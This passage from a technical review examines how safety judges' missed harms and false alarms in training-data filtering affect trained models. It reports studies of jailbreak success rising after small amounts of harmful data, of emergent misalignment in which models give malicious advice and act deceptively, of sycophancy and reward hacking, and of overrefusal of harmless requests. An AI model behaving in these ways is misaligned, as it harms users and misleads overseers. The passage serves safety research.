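Choosing a judge from another developer should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture. It reports the same for models that are individually accurate, which makes it harder to find two good judges that make different errors. Jev, Llama Guard and WildGuard come from three different developers, and the overlap was still about half. The safest approach is to measure the joint miss rate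 directly, by running both judges on the same labelled harmful responses and counting how many both miss.

### When "chosen" means safer, not safe

Sometimes the contamination comes from misreading a label. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted preference pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. They started with 92,840 pairs from the popular datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each response as safe or unsafe. Only 10,931 pairs, about 12%, met the requirement. GPT-4o-mini labeled 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe.

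This doesn't mean the original annotators got most of their labels wrong. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the paper that introduced the first dataset, explains that annotators compared two responses to each prompt and that each response also had its own safety label. The chosen response was the safer of the two, so if both were harmful, the chosen one was too.

HH-RLHF has a different problem, because its preferences cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audits the dataset and calls the effectiveness of training on such preferences unclear. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, someone asks for a US senator's home address. The rejected response politely refuses, and the chosen one cheerfully asks what the question is.

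The published percentages are enough to work out how the judge classified the pairs:

| Judge's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only about 0.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are the wrong way round by the verdicts of Kumar and colleagues' own judge, although they call the labels "effectively inverted". Most pairs compare two harmful responses. A model trained with DPO can still learn from such a pair that one response is worse than the other, but it gets no example of a safe answer. If a developer instead used the chosen responses for supervised fine-tuning, 82% of the training examples would be harmful by the judge's count.

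The cleaning also relied on a judge, and the higher the harm rate in the data, the larger the share of harmful responses among those a judge passes. GPT-4o-mini flagged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF. If it had the error rates of the running example, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the true harm rate among the chosen responses at 92%, and 57% of the responses it passed would be harmful. If its miss rate were 3% instead of 11%, that share would be 14%.

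Kumar and colleagues checked the judge against people, but on answers that models gave to safety benchmarks rather than on the cleaned pairs. Two authors labelled 100 responses that the judge had passed and 100 that it had flagged. Of the passed responses, 13% were harmful, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 21%. One of the flagged responses was safe. The cleaned dataset is surely better than the raw pairs for this purpose, but some of its "safe" responses are probably harmful.

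### Filtering the model's own output again and again

Developers can also repeat the process. The trained model writes new responses, the same judge filters them, and the next version of the model trains on what is left. If each model produces harmful responses at the rate they appear in its training data, the share of harmful responses left after filtering in one round becomes the share before filtering in the next.

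Repeating the process helps if the errors are random. Each round multiplies the odds of harm by 0.116, so contamination falls from 1.27% to 0.15% and then to 0.02%. But if the errors are systematic, and the 110 missed responses are all stories of a kind that the judge always passes, later rounds can't remove them and contamination stays at about 1.3%.

Systematic false alarms, by contrast, build up from round to round. If the model gives a straight answer to 90% of questions about drug doses and refuses the other 10%, and the judge flags 80% of the straight answers and none of the refusals, each round divides the odds of a straight answer by five. Straight answers fall to 64% of the kept responses after one round, 26% after two and 7% after three.

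Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse repeated filtering in linear regression, a setting simple enough for proofs. The data follow

$$y = x^\top\theta^\star + \xi$$

where θ* is a list of *p* true coefficients and ξ is random noise with variance σ². A developer estimates θ* from a small set of real data and uses the estimate to generate new values of *y*. A verifier, which plays the part of the judge, then accepts or rejects each example. It has its own idea of the coefficients, a centre θ_c, and accepts an example only if *y* is close enough to what that centre predicts:

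$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le w\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

*w* sets how strict the verifier is, and σ_c is its allowance for noise. The developer refits the model on only the accepted examples, then repeats the process. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias.

One round of this can improve the model even though it adds no real data. An estimate from a small sample is noisy, and the verifier discards the generated examples that are furthest from its centre, which pulls a bad estimate back. Leaving out a small cross term and other minor ones, the squared errors before and after the first round are

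$$\frac{\text{MSE}_0}{\sigma^2} = \sum_j \frac{1}{\mu_j^2}, \qquad \frac{\text{MSE}_1}{\sigma^2} \approx \sum_j\left(\frac{v_j}{n_1} + \frac{v_j^2}{\mu_j^2} + b_j^2\right)$$

The sums run over the directions in the data. The size of μ_j reflects how much real data there was in direction *j*, and *n*₁ is the number of accepted examples per direction. *v_j* is below 1 and measures how far filtering reduces the noise, while *b_j* comes from the verifier's bias. With plenty of generated data, the *v_j*/*n*₁ term is negligible, so the round helps if it reduces noise by more than it adds bias.

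Suppose a model estimates a single number over repeated rounds of filtering and retraining. The true value is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts anything between −1 and 2, a range centred on 0.5. The first estimate, from very little data, is −1. The model generates values around −1, the verifier rejects the lower half, and the accepted values average −0.21, which becomes the next estimate. With unlimited samples, further rounds give 0.12, 0.30 and 0.39. The error shrinks from 1 to 0.21 to 0.12, then grows as the estimate approaches 0.5.

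The estimate stops at 0.5, the centre of the accepted range, because the verifier rejects as many high values as low ones there and the average no longer moves. Before that point, the verifier rejects more values on one side, which shifts the average towards the centre. Later rounds don't pull the estimate towards 0 because the real data was used only at the start.

Yi and colleagues prove the general version. After *k* rounds,

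$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_k - \theta_c\rVert^2 \le q^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_0 - \theta_c\rVert^2 + p\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{q^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}$$

for some *q* between 0 and 1. The first term is what remains of the starting distance from the verifier's centre, and it shrinks every round. The second is sampling noise, which disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. An unbiased verifier therefore leads the model to the truth. With a slightly biased one, the model improves for a while and then levels off or gets worse, and a strongly biased one can leave it worse than it started. Making the verifier stricter only gets the model to the same place faster. In a simulation with 60 rounds and a biased verifier, the estimate settled at the verifier's centre, as the theorem predicts.

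For a safety judge, the equivalent of the centre would be the kind of answer it scores as acceptable, including the harms it misses and the topics it tends to mark down. This is an analogy, because the proof needs a single correct set of coefficients and language has no equivalent. The paper's experiments with generative models support parts of it. A model that generates handwritten digits started from 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier scored as most realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

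The third experiment used a small language model that summarised news stories. Its scores rose over the first of 15 rounds and then levelled off, while a version without filtering hardly improved. This shows that the early gain also occurs in text. But the verifier scored each summary against a human-written one, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a language model would take on the bias of a judge that has no reference answer.

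## How missed harms change the trained model

In the running example, the judge's 110 misses make up 1.27% of the trained model's data. In experiments with small amounts of harmful data, the effect has ranged from nothing measurable to a rise of 50 percentage points in attack success, so the damage depends on more than this share.

### How much contamination it takes

The first evidence came from researchers who deliberately trained safe models on harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. By 2024, one group had removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples, and another had done the same to GPT-4 with 340. A third group found that even a small percentage of harmful examples in otherwise benign data made a model less safe. That mixture is closer to what remains when a filter misses some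 harmful examples.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed 65 or 97 harmful exchanges into about 41,600 ordinary conversations, along with about 120 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. The harmful exchanges made up roughly 0.2% of the training set. (The paper gives the share as below 0.025%, which contradicts its own counts.) The table compares the resulting models with models trained on the ordinary conversations alone.

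| Model and source of harmful examples | Harmful examples | Attack success without them | Attack success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ToxicChat | 97 | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, XSTest | 65 | 0% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ToxicChat | 97 | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, XSTest | 65 | 70% | 100% |

The test sets had only 30 and 20 prompts, so Gemma's rise on ToxicChat amounts to two prompts. But attack success rose in all four cases, and a jump from 0 to 10 prompts out of 20 is hard to attribute to chance. The dataset in the running example is much smaller than these training sets but contains about as many harmful examples.

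*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) reports a smaller effect from much larger shares of harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,000 exchanges from BeaverTails. A moderation model labelled 35.2% of the trained model's responses harmful when 10% of the training examples were harmful, and 40.9% when 30% were. When the researchers removed every example that people had labelled harmful from the 30% mixture, the figure was still 32.0%. If harm rises steadily between 0% and 30% contamination, contamination of 1.27% would add only about 0.4 percentage points.

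The two studies' results may differ because some models refused more than others to begin with. Llama 3 gave no harmful help on the XSTest prompts until Pan and colleagues added harmful examples, which changed its behavior a lot. Gemma already complied with most of the ToxicChat prompts and changed little. The Llama 2 model also produced many responses that the moderation model flagged as harmful, even with clean data.

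Ordinary quality checks would have missed the change in Llama 2. Its answers to harmless questions were about as close to the reference answers when 30% of its training data was harmful (0.504 on a standard similarity measure) as when none was (0.511).

#### The report about GPT-4o

A widely repeated warning that a model deteriorates sharply when 10–25% of its fine-tuning data are incorrect comes from *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. They varied the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90% and used either obvious or subtle errors. A language model then graded each trained model's answers to 100 questions in the same field.

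The paper's tables don't support the warning. These are the results for obvious errors, as percentages of answers:

| Wrong training data | Code: poor or dangerous | Finance: dangerous | Health: dangerous | Law: dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 75% | 29 | 51 | 51 | 37 |
| 90% | 49 | 72 | 71 | 87 |

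The models gave almost no dangerous answers when 10–25% of their training data was wrong, but such answers were common when 75–90% was wrong. The paper describes its mixtures by their share of correct data, so the warning may come from misreading 10–25% correct as 10–25% incorrect.

One measure, the share of "excellent" answers, had already fallen at 10% wrong data, from 89% to 16% in finance and from 78% to 9% in law. But Ouyang and colleagues had no model fine-tuned on entirely correct data, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop.

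#### Noise that does little

Models can also tolerate a good deal of noise in tasks unrelated to safety. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes tests on three models. Llama 2 classified the sentiment of reviews with 94.1% accuracy after training on clean data and 95.1% after training with 30% of the labels flipped. With 40% flipped, its accuracy fell to 85.1%. The accuracy of the much smaller Qwen2 0.5B fell from 94.4% to 81.6% with 30% of the labels flipped. Typing and grammar errors in the inputs usually had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. With typing errors at the 20% level, Qwen2's question-answering score rose from 68.0 to 70.0.

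A harmful response that the judge misses is more like a flipped label than a typing error, because the model learns to reproduce the wrong output. It can also be worse than a randomly flipped label. In the sentiment data, correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones for every kind of review, but when a judge's misses are systematic, the missed responses may make up most of what the model sees on a topic.

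### Why the damage spreads

Bad training data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the data don't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case (Betley and colleagues, 2025), models were fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), these models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for an educational purpose.

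That last comparison suggests that the models were learning more than a coding habit, because the same code had a different effect when there was an innocent reason for writing it. Later studies, which Reddy and colleagues also review, found internal features resembling a "misaligned persona" that predict and control the effect, and found that different kinds of bad data push models towards a shared internal direction. One explanation is that a general change in character fits the training data at least as well as a narrow rule such as "write bad code but behave well otherwise", and is more stable.

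In the GPT-4o experiments, training on wrong financial advice also led to harmful answers on other subjects. A model trained on mostly wrong advice told one user to pour water on a burning pan of oil and told another that scuba diving requires no training. With obvious errors, the rate of harmful answers to questions outside finance was zero when up to 50% of the data was wrong, 9.5% at 75% and 22.5% at 90%. Subtle errors, which a judge is more likely to miss, produced a lower rate than obvious ones at 75% (5.0%) but a higher rate at 90% (38.9%).

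However, the effect does not always occur. Ouyang and colleagues found no harmful answers to general questions after training on code, even when 90% of it was wrong. Their health results can't settle the question, because the published table repeats the finance figures exactly. Together, these experiments suggest that broad misalignment is a serious risk when data is heavily contaminated but unlikely at 1.27% contamination, unless the missed examples are much more harmful than bad financial advice.

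### Harmless data that weakens safety

Fine-tuning could make a model less safe even if the judge missed no harmful examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca, two widely used sets of everyday instructions and answers. They used versions of the datasets without any safety-related questions, and trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds. For every combination, the fine-tuned model complied with substantially more harmful requests than the original.

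Training on the same questions with answers that the Llama model had written itself did far less damage. Most of the harm therefore came from the content or style of the original answers and not from fine-tuning itself.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, offer an explanation based on the internal activations of Llama 3. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more inclined to comply with both. To measure this inclination, the researchers averaged the activations for responses that comply with harmful requests and subtracted the average for refusals. The result is a "compliance direction", *v*. Each training example then gets the score

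$$\text{score} = \left(h(y') - h(y)\right)\cdot v$$

where *y′* is the answer in the training data, *y* is the answer the model would have given, and *h* is the average activation over an answer. A high score means that training on the example would push the model towards compliance. If the model trains on its own answers, *y′* and *y* are the same and the score is zero, which fits the mild effect that Fraser and colleagues found.

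A judge that reads only an example's content cannot detect whether training on it will make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to rank the Dolly examples by their estimated probability of being unsafe, then trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 rated safest. Attacks on the trained model succeeded 66.75% of the time, compared with 37% after training on 1,000 random examples and 12.75% for the original model. On Alpaca, however, training on the safest-rated examples led to a lower attack success rate than training on random ones (18.75% against 36.75%).

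The Dolly result probably overstates how badly the judge did. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, and their random Dolly examples produced attack success rates of 55.25% on Llama 3 and 50.5% on Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 rate is almost the same as the 51% that Zhang and colleagues report for Llama Guard's safest examples, so it is fairer to conclude that the judge's ranking didn't help on Dolly than that it did harm. Some baseline rows in the DataShield tables are also identical for different models, which suggests copying errors.

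Not all harmless data has this effect. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a cleaned version of Alpaca barely changed the harmfulness of three models. It argues that harmless data is dangerous when it teaches a model to answer requests it used to refuse.

### Filtering by effect instead of content

If harmless-looking examples can do damage, a filter needs to estimate what each example would do to the model. One way is to use gradients. An example's gradient, *g*, records how its loss would change with each of the model's weights, and training moves the weights a small step, η, against it. To a first approximation, training on example *z* changes the loss on a known harmful response *t* by

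$$\Delta \ell(t) \approx -\eta\, g(z)\cdot g(t)$$

When the product of the two gradients is positive, training on *z* makes the harmful response more likely, even if the two texts are unrelated.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code with those of harmful answers to questions that weren't about code. They measured AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Both models had already become misaligned, so these results show that gradients can help trace a known problem, but are weaker evidence that gradients would have caught the insecure code before training.

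The researchers also used gradients to filter Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 training examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe responses. For comparison, they prompted a Qwen model to score every example for safety and removed the 20% it rated least safe. The table shows how often jailbreak prompts succeeded after training.

| Trained model | No filtering | Prompted judge | Gradient filter |
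|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge's filtering made almost no difference. The gradient filter helped all three models and mostly preserved their other abilities, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded against each model. It tended to remove arithmetic word problems and examples with failed Python runs, which no safety policy would cover. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether those features cause the damage.

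Comparing internal representations is cheaper than comparing gradients. Li and colleagues find the layer whose strength most affects how often a model refuses. They then score each training example by how closely its representation there resembles harmful answers, minus how closely it resembles refusals:

$$\text{score} = \text{sim}(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \text{sim}(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 riskiest Alpaca examples raised attack success from 3.5% to 39%, while training on the 1,000 safest lowered it to 0%. This shows that the risk score reflects real differences between examples, but a developer would normally remove some examples from a dataset and keep the rest. When Li and colleagues filtered datasets for code, medicine and mathematics, attack success was between zero and six percentage points lower than with random filtering.

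Filtering by the compliance score also leaves much of the damage in place. After training on 10,000 Dolly examples, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 79% of the time. Removing the riskiest 20% of examples reduced this to 60%, still nearly five times the original model's 12.75%. On Alpaca, the same method reduced attack success from 23.75% to 14.25%, close to the original rate. One fixed percentage doesn't suit every dataset, and the damage in Dolly seems to be spread over more than a fifth of its examples.

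#### Catching more harm does not always make a safer model

Choi and colleagues compared several filters on their BeaverTails mixtures. One used a language model prompted to judge whether each example was harmful to use for fine-tuning. In four of the five mixtures, the resulting model was more harmful than one trained after random removal. With 30% harmful data, for example, harmfulness was 40.5% with the prompted judge and 37.5% with random removal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random filter removed as many examples as the researchers' own method, and training on fewer examples can itself reduce the damage. But the prompted judge clearly removed little of the data that made the model harmful.

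The paper's own method finds the direction in which the examples' internal representations vary most and removes the examples that lie far out along it. At its best setting on the 30% mixture, it caught only 59% of the harmful examples (a miss rate of 0.41), and nearly half of what it removed was safe. Its false-alarm rate was about 0.22 and its J about 0.37. Yet filtering with this method gave a harm score of 29.6%, slightly better than the 32.0% from removing exactly the examples that people had labelled harmful. The gap is small, but it could mean that some of the "false alarms" were harmless-looking examples that weakened safety.

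Pan and colleagues found a larger gap between two filters with the same error rates, Llama Guard 3 and a filter that used gradients to find examples similar to a few that people had confirmed were harmful. Each filter removed 100 examples from the XSTest mixture, 57 of them harmful, and left eight or nine harmful examples in the data. Attacks on Llama 3 then succeeded on 10 of 20 test prompts (50%) with Llama Guard, the same rate as with no filtering, and on 1 of 20 (5%) with the gradient filter. The filters may have left different harmful examples or removed different safe ones, and random variation between training runs may account for part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a judge's miss rate does not fully predict the safety of the model trained on the data it filters.

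### Traits that pass through clean data

Cloud and colleagues reported a more puzzling case, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave one model a trait, for example by prompting it to be obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. If a harmful trait passed between models in this way, the data would contain nothing for a safety judge to flag.

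It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B among the models in which researchers have found it. But as its title indicates, the paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Africa and Mani planned to include subliminal learning in their experiments for *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) but dropped it because they couldn't produce it reliably across models and datasets.

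Their paper has a simpler example of clean data teaching bad behaviour. They trained models on exchanges in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Every answer is correct, so a filter for accuracy or harm would pass them all. But a model can fit this data just as well by learning to agree with the user, and some models later confirmed wrong answers.

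Africa and Mani then retrained misaligned models on their own outputs, using several methods to produce or select the responses. This usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The best methods for each problem led to improvement in about three-quarters or more of the runs. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method. A developer who relies on a model's own outputs to limit the damage from fine-tuning should therefore also test for unwanted behavior the model already has.

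### Separating missed harm from invisible harm

When a trained model has become less safe, its developer can check whether the judge's errors contributed by comparing three models: the original, one trained on the data the judge filtered, and one trained on the same data after people have removed all the harm they can find. If the first trained model is less safe than the second, the harm the judge missed caused the difference. Any loss of safety between the original and the human-filtered model is damage that no content judge could have prevented.

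Suppose attack success is 5% for the original model, 20% after training on data filtered by the judge, and 18% after training on data filtered by people. The judge's misses account for two points of the increase, and harmless-looking data accounts for the other 13. Labelling a whole dataset by hand is rarely affordable, but researchers can make this comparison with a few thousand examples, as Choi and colleagues did.

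On the 30% mixture, the trained model's harm score was 40.9% with no filtering, 40.5% after filtering with the prompted judge, and 32.0% after removing all the labelled harm. The judge therefore achieved only 0.4 points of the 8.9-point reduction possible with perfect content filtering. The remaining 32.0% is harder to interpret because it combines the original model's behaviour, the effect of the harmless data, and any errors by the moderation model that did the scoring.

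How much of a model's attack success rate comes from missed harmful examples depends on the model and the kind of harm. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, Llama 3's rate on XSTest was zero without the harmful examples, so the whole increase came with adding them. Gemma's rate on ToxicChat was already 83.3% without them, so even a perfect judge could have done little to lower it.

The developer should train each version several times, because the random seed alone can change how often a model complies with harmful requests. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, it moved the rate from 73% to 82%. That nine-point difference is as large as the full benefit of perfect filtering in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

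## How false alarms, and correct labels too, lead to overrefusal

A false alarm can teach the trained model to refuse harmless requests, even though it puts nothing harmful into the training data. Correctly labelled data can teach the same thing, so overrefusal doesn't prove that the judge mislabelled anything.

### From a false alarm to a refusal

False alarms lead to overrefusal most directly when the judge labels prompts, because each false alarm makes a refusal the training target for a harmless question. If the 10,000 items in the running example were prompts, about a third of the refusals in the training data would be wrong. If 400 of the 450 false alarms came from 500 harmless questions about drug doses, the model would train on refusals for 80% of questions like the nurse's.

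A filter on responses can instead change the balance between refusals and answers. Suppose the data contain 500 good, safe responses about drug doses, of which 440 are answers to people like the nurse and 60 are refusals to people who have said they want to poison someone. The judge flags 400 of the answers and none of the refusals.

| Safe responses about drug doses | Before filtering | After filtering |
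|---|---|---|
| Straight answers to harmless questions | 440 | 40 |
| Refusals of harmful questions | 60 | 60 |
| Refusals as a share of the total | 12% | 60% |

What the model learns from the remaining 100 depends on how well it distinguishes the two kinds of question. If it detects the stated wish to poison someone, it can still learn to refuse only the people who express that wish. If it detects only the topic, its best estimate of the probability of a refusal is 0.6, and a chatbot that always gives its most likely reply will refuse the nurse every time. The same model would have answered the nurse if it had been trained on the unfiltered data, where refusals made up 12%. So false alarms can cause overrefusal even when every refusal left in the data is correct.

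In preference training, a false alarm can reverse a pair so that the refusal is preferred. DPO gives each pair a weight of σ(−*d*), where *d* is how far the model already scores the preferred response above the rejected one. At the start of training, *d* is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If training on correct pairs then leads the model to score straight answers 2 points above refusals, another correct pair has a weight of 0.12 and a reversed pair has a weight of 0.88, so one false alarm counts for about as much as seven correct labels.

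(Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts into safety training to stop the model from refusing everything.)

The best evidence that deleted answers matter comes from *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers added answers to training data. They generated prompts that look harmful but aren't, kept only those that at least one language model refused, and wrote answers for about 15,000 of them. Fine-tuning on these answers substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without making models less safe overall. Removing such answers should therefore increase unnecessary refusals, although the researchers didn't test this.

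### How refusal spreads from correct labels

Safety training usually includes harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that models that block over 95% of unsafe prompts after such training also start to refuse harmless ones.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues measured this side effect by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but refusals of "seemingly toxic" prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, rose above 20%.

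Refusal seems to have become more likely even for prompts unrelated to harm. When the smallest model was asked to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability that it would begin its reply with one of a list of stock refusal phrases reached about 10% during training. That figure is not the share of ordinary prompts the model refused, and the list is broad enough to include a plain "No".

Lu and colleagues explain the spread with the kind of gradient comparison that other researchers use to trace harmful training examples. If a model trains on a refusal of a toxic prompt *x*, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt *x′* is roughly

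$$\Delta P(\text{refusal}\mid x') \propto K(x', x), \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$$

Here *z* is the set of scores the model gives to every possible first token of its reply, and ∇_θ *z* is how those scores change with the model's weights. If the scores for two prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways, *K* is large, and training on one prompt also changes the reply to the other. The analysis covers only the first token because the opening of a reply largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

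Using 25 prompts of each type, the researchers found that *K* between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high and stayed high throughout training. The model was learning to refuse without getting better at telling the two types apart. The published measure is the overall size of *K*, which can't be negative, so it shows how strongly one prompt affects another but not in which direction. The rise in refusals shows that the effect was toward refusing.

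Lu and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment. Before safety training, they used contrastive learning to make the model's internal representations of toxic and seemingly toxic prompts less similar. They then trained on the same 21,000 examples as before. For comparison, they also added seemingly toxic prompts from the XSTest benchmark to the ordinary safety training. The table gives average refusal rates on four other sets of harmless prompts, calculated from the published results.

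| Model | Safety training alone | With XSTest prompts added | With contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23% | 23% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28% | 23% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 18% | 9% |

The contrastive stage roughly halved refusals. Safety improved for the smallest model and fell by one or two points for the others, while scores on some knowledge tests fell by up to six points. The safety data contained the same refusals with and without this stage, so about half of the overrefusal came from how the model generalised from them. Label errors can't explain the difference, because the 1,000 toxic prompts were also the same. Some of those prompts may still have been harmless, since they came from HH-RLHF, a loosely labelled source.

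The remedy still depends on correctly labeling prompts as toxic or only seemingly toxic. If a judge confuses the two, a model trained on its labels would learn to confuse them as well.

### Refusal triggers

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless language. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but a model trained on a refusal of this request can learn to associate them with refusing. The researchers call such cues refusal triggers.

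To isolate what triggers refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harmful intent but keep as much of the rest as possible. Instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet became instructions for opening one legally. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these rewrites. After training on only the harmful prompts paired with refusals, it refused all of the rewrites. When the training also included ordinary instructions and gave the refusals less weight, it still refused 71% of the close rewrites, but 45% of looser ones that dropped many of the original details.

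This suggested the simple remedy of training on the harmless rewrites, paired with helpful answers. The researchers compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca. The table shows how the uncensored Llama 3 responded to harmless prompts and to one set of harmful ones.

| Harmless data used in safety training | Refusals: everyday requests | Refusals: school maths | Refusals: hard borderline prompts | Attack success |
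|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 generic examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples limited overrefusal far more, although there were only about one-ninetieth as many of them. In these results, refusals were well above the original level, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings them below it. More attacks also succeeded with their method.

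Xue and colleagues' model refused 96% of school maths problems, which is much worse than anything Lu and colleagues report, even though ordinary examples vastly outnumbered refusals in both experiments. The training recipe probably explains part of the gap. Xue and colleagues weighted refusals and ordinary examples separately, so the refusals may have counted for much more than their number suggests.

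A further test gives better evidence that the match itself matters. When the researchers replaced the matched examples with the loosest rewrites, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 60%, slightly more than with the generic data.

This makes a judge's false alarms more harmful than deleting the same number of safe examples at random. A judge is most likely to flag harmless text by mistake when it resembles harmful text, and such text is also the best at stopping refusal from spreading. Losing 400 answers about drug doses could therefore matter more than losing several thousand recipes. A developer who replaced the deleted answers with random safe examples would restore the dataset's size but little of its protection against overrefusal.

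### How the wording of refusals contributes

Refusals in training data tend to sound alike. Many begin with an apology and "I cannot", then explain the problem. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether this wording contributes to overrefusal. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the responses to the harmful requests were written. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

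| Response to harmful training requests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 2%, 4% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then explanation | 55% | 2%, 2% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% |

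Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, with a small loss of safety on one of the two harmful test sets. A language model graded the answers, counting partial refusals and overcautious replies as refusals, and its grades agreed well with human ones. The increase therefore isn't just because the new responses lacked the phrases that refusal detectors search for.

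The friendly opening did almost as much damage as the refusal, so repeating an opening seems to matter as well as its wording. Kim and Kim suggest that a fixed opening encourages the model to respond to superficial cues. When they removed one word at a time from harmless prompts, the model trained on stock refusals reacted most to risky-sounding words such as "kill", while the model trained on explanations reacted to words that carried the question's meaning.

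They also added the stock refusal only to training responses where the request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% when no response had a stock refusal. For "steal", the share fell from 64% to 52%. "Money" had the largest fall, from 60% to 36%, but most of it wasn't specific to that word, because the share of money questions answered also fell to 42% when the refusals were tied to any of the other words. Each test had only 50 questions, so a six-point fall for "kill" amounts to three answers.

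If a developer turns flagged prompts into refusals, the damage from a false alarm therefore depends partly on the refusal's wording. Even when the judge is wrong, an explanation that names the supposed danger would probably do less harm than a stock apology.

### Toxicity filters and text about minorities

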